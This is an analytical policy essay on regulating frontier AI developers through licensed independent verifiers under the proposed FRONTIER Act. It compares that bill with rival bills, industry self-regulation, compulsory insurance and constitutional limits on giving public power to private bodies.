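In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han test regulatory markets with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. In the model, AI companies can skip safety work to get ahead of competitors, and regulators can either invest in methods good enough to catch them or save the money.

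Bova and colleagues find that paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch can easily fail to motivate them, because companies learn how thorough their regulator is and behave accordingly. They instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays regulators unless it finds that they missed something they should have caught.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that good methods cost a regulator $1 million per company, the government's reward is $5 million, and companies behave safely only if their regulator is thorough.

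| | Thorough regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Behaves safely | Cuts corners |
| Regulator's profit with a bounty | –$1 million, since there is nothing to catch | $0 |
| Regulator's profit with vigilant incentives | $4 million | $5 million, or $0 if the government discovers the miss |

With a bounty, the thorough regulator loses money by doing its job well. With vigilant incentives, the careless regulator can expect $5 million × (1 – *p*), where *p* is the chance that the government discovers a violation the regulator missed. This is less than $4 million only if *p* is above 20%, so the government must discover more than one in five of these missed violations.

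The model is theoretical and can't predict how real regulators would behave, but it shows that a government can't simply license private regulators and leave them alone. The government needs people who can find what the regulators miss, and governments have too few of them.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

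The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines frontier models and catastrophic risk much as Illinois does. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an outsider every year to check that they follow it. A "very large" developer would also have to hire an IVO to assess whether its measures are adequate. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

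The process for the adequacy assessment has several steps:

1. An organisation applies for a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It submits its own plan, which must cover its benchmarks and other methods, how it will prescribe and check corrective action, how it will keep up with new technology, and who will do the work.
2. The Under Secretary can license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.
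3. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
4. The IVO reports at least every six months, and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond. The IVO then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate, and the developer must pass this opinion on to the Under Secretary.
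6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

These rules would fix several weaknesses of existing audits. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its Mythos 5.1 assessment before METR signed off on it, but under this bill a developer would see the IVO's report no earlier than the government did. Illinois gives officials only a redacted copy of the audit, while federal officials could get the full IVO report and the evidence behind it on request. The IVO would also have an express right to interview staff, and its report would have to describe any material limits on its access.

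The assessment must cover models that only the developer's employees use. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must report the change within seven days. This would help because yearly audits can describe a model the developer has already replaced.

The bill doesn't require the developer to take the corrective actions the IVO recommends, though the Under Secretary's regulations could require this in some circumstances. A developer that refuses to give the IVO access can be fined up to $1 million a day. But a developer that provides access, fails the assessment and explains why it disagrees may face no penalty unless the danger is imminent.

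The bill also depends on methods that may not be good enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework has this problem, since its third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methodologies that nobody has developed yet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO starts up to a year after the government first licenses one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary strictly enforced the requirement that every element of a plan be adequate, there might be no IVO to hire, but lenient enforcement could let the first IVOs get licences for weak methods.

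### When benefits outweigh catastrophe

The IVO must assess whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The benefits exceed the expected loss only if the probability of the catastrophe is below 2%. An IVO that puts the probability at 1% would therefore pass the model, and one that puts it at 3% would fail it. Both IVOs could be honest, competent and faithful to their approved plans.

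Experience would do little to settle the disagreement. If each model really had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, independent of the others, there would still be a 54% chance that 20 models in a row caused none (0.97²⁰). At 1%, the chance would be 82%. A lenient IVO could therefore easily go years without being proved wrong.

The estimate of benefits matters just as much. If the developer persuaded the second IVO that its model was worth $50 billion, the dividing line would rise to 5% and the model would pass with the same 3% risk. The developer knows most about the model's commercial value and has a strong incentive to estimate it optimistically. The Under Secretary could set rules for counting benefits, but the bill doesn't require such rules.

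A more basic flaw is that the test compares totals. Suppose that, for the model with a 1% risk, a safeguard costing $1 billion would reduce the expected loss from $10 billion to $2 billion. The safeguard is clearly worth having, since it prevents $8 billion of expected losses, but the definition doesn't require it because the model passes without it. American courts often handle this better in negligence cases by asking whether an extra precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Congress could fix the definition by adding the same question.

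The test also doesn't account for who gets the benefits and who bears the risk. The developer's customers and shareholders might get most of the $20 billion, while a pandemic could kill people who had never used the model. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make such trade-offs. The bill establishes that benefits can justify some catastrophic risk but leaves IVOs to decide how much to accept in each case, which brings back part of the democratic deficit.

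### Whether licensing makes up for the developer's choice

The strongest objection to the bill is that the developer chooses and pays its IVO. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build "a competitive marketplace". IVOs in this marketplace would compete for business from the companies they examine. Because each IVO proposes its own methods, a developer could compare the approved plans and hire the IVO whose plan was least demanding.

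Credit rating agencies had a similar problem. They judge the probability that a borrower will fail to repay, and American regulators long relied on ratings from agencies they had recognised. Borrowers usually pay for the ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares two agencies that had both originally charged investors. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and for a few years its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers in 1974, and its ratings rose to match. Other things could have changed in 1974, but the comparison isolates the effect of charging borrowers unusually well.

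Several of the bill's safeguards would help. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. The head of each assessment would have to sign the report and certify that it left out nothing important. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it seriously departed from its plan, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. An IVO could keep its licence in this last case by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is close to the vigilant incentives that Bova and colleagues recommend.

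It's unclear whether the threat of revocation would be strong enough to make IVOs report serious problems. Suppose an IVO has three equally valuable clients and would lose one by reporting a serious problem, but all three if it stayed silent and the government caught it. The incentive inequality for any paid auditor implies that reporting is more profitable only if the chance of getting caught exceeds one in three. A shortage of IVOs could also make the Under Secretary hesitate to revoke a licence, as with the EU's notified bodies.

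The rules for IVOs also have gaps. The bill forbids developers from making a compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, but its section on IVOs contains no such ban. Nor does that section require developers to change IVOs after some years or limit their freedom to dismiss one that finds too many problems. The Under Secretary could address these gaps in the regulations on conflicts of interest. But making an IVO "independent from the artificial intelligence industry" would be harder if a handful of AI developers provided nearly all its income.

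The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's willful misconduct led to death or serious physical injury. The victim would need "clear and convincing evidence" of this, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and couldn't demand documents from the IVO until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. People who lost only property couldn't sue the IVO. Some protection is reasonable, since no small organisation would take the work if one mistake could expose it to claims of $1 trillion. But the bill protects even a grossly careless IVO from lawsuits, and sets no fine for gross carelessness. Legislators could have capped the damages instead.

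IVOs also need employees who are willing to disclose what the official records omit. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations of the new rules.

The most direct solution would be for the Under Secretary to assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a common fund. Large developers would already have to pay fees to cover the government's cost of registering them. But a similar idea has failed before. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain bonds, but the final law only required a study, and the markets regulator never adopted the system.

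### The revised bill and its rivals

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, as Targeted News Service reported. The biggest change is that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits for catastrophic risk, and would probably have blocked the Illinois audit. The revised bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, previously the bill's main Republican backer, hasn't formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

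The change met one demand in a September letter to Senate leaders from ARI (2026) and other groups, which asked Congress to preserve the states' powers. The leaders were working on their own framework, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have overridden state laws and given developers a legal duty of care. The revised FRONTIER Act doesn't meet the letter's main request, which was for the government, rather than AI companies, to set binding safety standards.

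Members of Congress have two other major proposals to choose from, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own.

| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | IVOs that developers choose | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | Blocked in several areas |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | It could block dangerous models | Kept |
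| MONITOR Act | IVOs | By refusing approval, which every advanced model would need before release | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce could block release | Kept |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | By first proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Some overridden |

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic replied that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Without licences, developers could hire any evaluator that met the law's general conditions, and the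 government would have no licence to revoke if an evaluator was careless.

The SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem of paid verifiers by placing government staff inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The US government similarly keeps examiners on site at the largest banks, but public examiners can also become too friendly with the companies they supervise. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report found that its examiners had deferred too much to the banks.

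The government would also have to hire the evaluators, and it could need hundreds if Stein and colleagues' estimate is right. Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem, but it would give the government some time to hire if Congress provided the money early enough.

The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. Developers will therefore choose their auditors before any licensing scheme exists. If Congress creates one later, these auditors will have a head start, and the first licence applications may well describe their methods.

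### A single regulator run by the industry

Another option is a single private regulator that every developer must join. American stockbrokers have had one for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and is funded mainly by their fees and fines. It writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them, while the SEC approves the rules and reviews its decisions.

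A body like FINRA would stop developers from looking for a lenient verifier, because there would be only one. But an AI regulator with five or six members would depend heavily on each of them for funding, whereas losing one broker hardly affects FINRA's budget. The members could also agree on rules that suited them and kept out smaller competitors.

The nuclear industry shows that a small group of companies can sometimes police itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant, so each company had a reason to care about the others' safety. The institute could also rely on a public regulator with the power to close plants. AI developers might also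 all suffer from one developer's disaster, but they compete fiercely to release better models, and nuclear operators had no equivalent reason to compete.

### Compulsory insurance

The nuclear industry is also the main model for compulsory AI insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes making frontier developers liable, up to a limit, for catastrophes even if they weren't careless, and requiring them to insure that liability. Insurers would then have their own money at stake, and could inspect developers, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse to cover the worst. This has worked for some other technologies. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sold insurance against boiler explosions and sent engineers to inspect the boilers it covered.

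Insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three companies, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, but few such records exist for AI. Many customers also use the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

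The size of the possible losses is an even bigger obstacle. Insurers worldwide paid roughly $140 billion for natural disasters in 2024, so a $1 trillion catastrophe would equal about seven years of such claims. For nuclear accidents, American law requires each plant to carry $500 million of private insurance and makes all operators contribute to a pool after a larger accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything beyond that.

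Such a limit also weakens the insurer's incentives. If AI insurers had to pay at most $16 billion per catastrophe, they would lose the same amount whether it cost $16 billion or $1 trillion, so they would have no more financial reason to prevent the larger one. At a probability of 1%, the trillion-dollar catastrophe would have an expected cost of $10 billion to society but only $160 million to the insurers.

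Insurers may also supervise their customers less closely than Trout hopes, since cyber insurers have mostly let lawyers withhold investigation reports. Compulsory insurance might work better for smaller and more frequent harms, such as an AI agent deleting a client's data. For catastrophes, it would at least provide some money for victims.

### Limits on giving public power to private bodies

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president. Courts have inferred limits on how much of either power Congress can give to private bodies, and these limits would affect what a licensed verifier could do.

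The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the larger coal producers and representatives of the miners agree on hours and wages for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down because it gave some companies power over others, whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission decided whether to approve them.

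A recent dispute over FINRA involved a similar distinction. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, sued when FINRA tried to expel it through a fast procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would put Alpine out of business, so a later review might come too late. The ruling was preliminary and didn't change FINRA's other powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

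In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to rely on a private body's advice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies to pay for services in poor and rural areas. It sets the charge using a private nonprofit's estimates of how much money the programme will need. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the nonprofit only makes recommendations and the FCC makes the decision.

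An IVO under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably fall on the permitted side of this line. It would assess the developer, recommend corrective action and alert officials, but only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. Unlike the coal producers, who competed with each other, the IVO wouldn't compete with the developers it assessed. The scheme is also easier to defend in court because developers don't automatically have to follow the IVO's recommendations.

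Versions that gave private regulators more power would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. If Congress let a private regulator write binding rules and fine developers for breaking them, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, it would be wise to have a public agency approve the rules and hear appeals before serious penalties took effect. Public review would also be wise if a law required an IVO's approval before a model's release, since an unfavourable assessment could hurt a developer as badly as expulsion from FINRA would have hurt Alpine. A developer should be able to get a quick decision from an official.

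States would have to follow their own constitutions, and some are stricter than the federal constitution about giving power to private bodies. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation of cotton growers charge other growers to pay for killing boll weevils, an insect pest.

The federal limits are a poor guide to how closely an agency should supervise private bodies. The FCC's telephone charge takes effect unless the commission acts within 14 days, yet the Supreme Court accepted that the FCC was in control. An Under Secretary who approved IVOs' work simply by not objecting might also satisfy the courts, but would be unlikely to catch more than one in five of the problems that careless verifiers miss.
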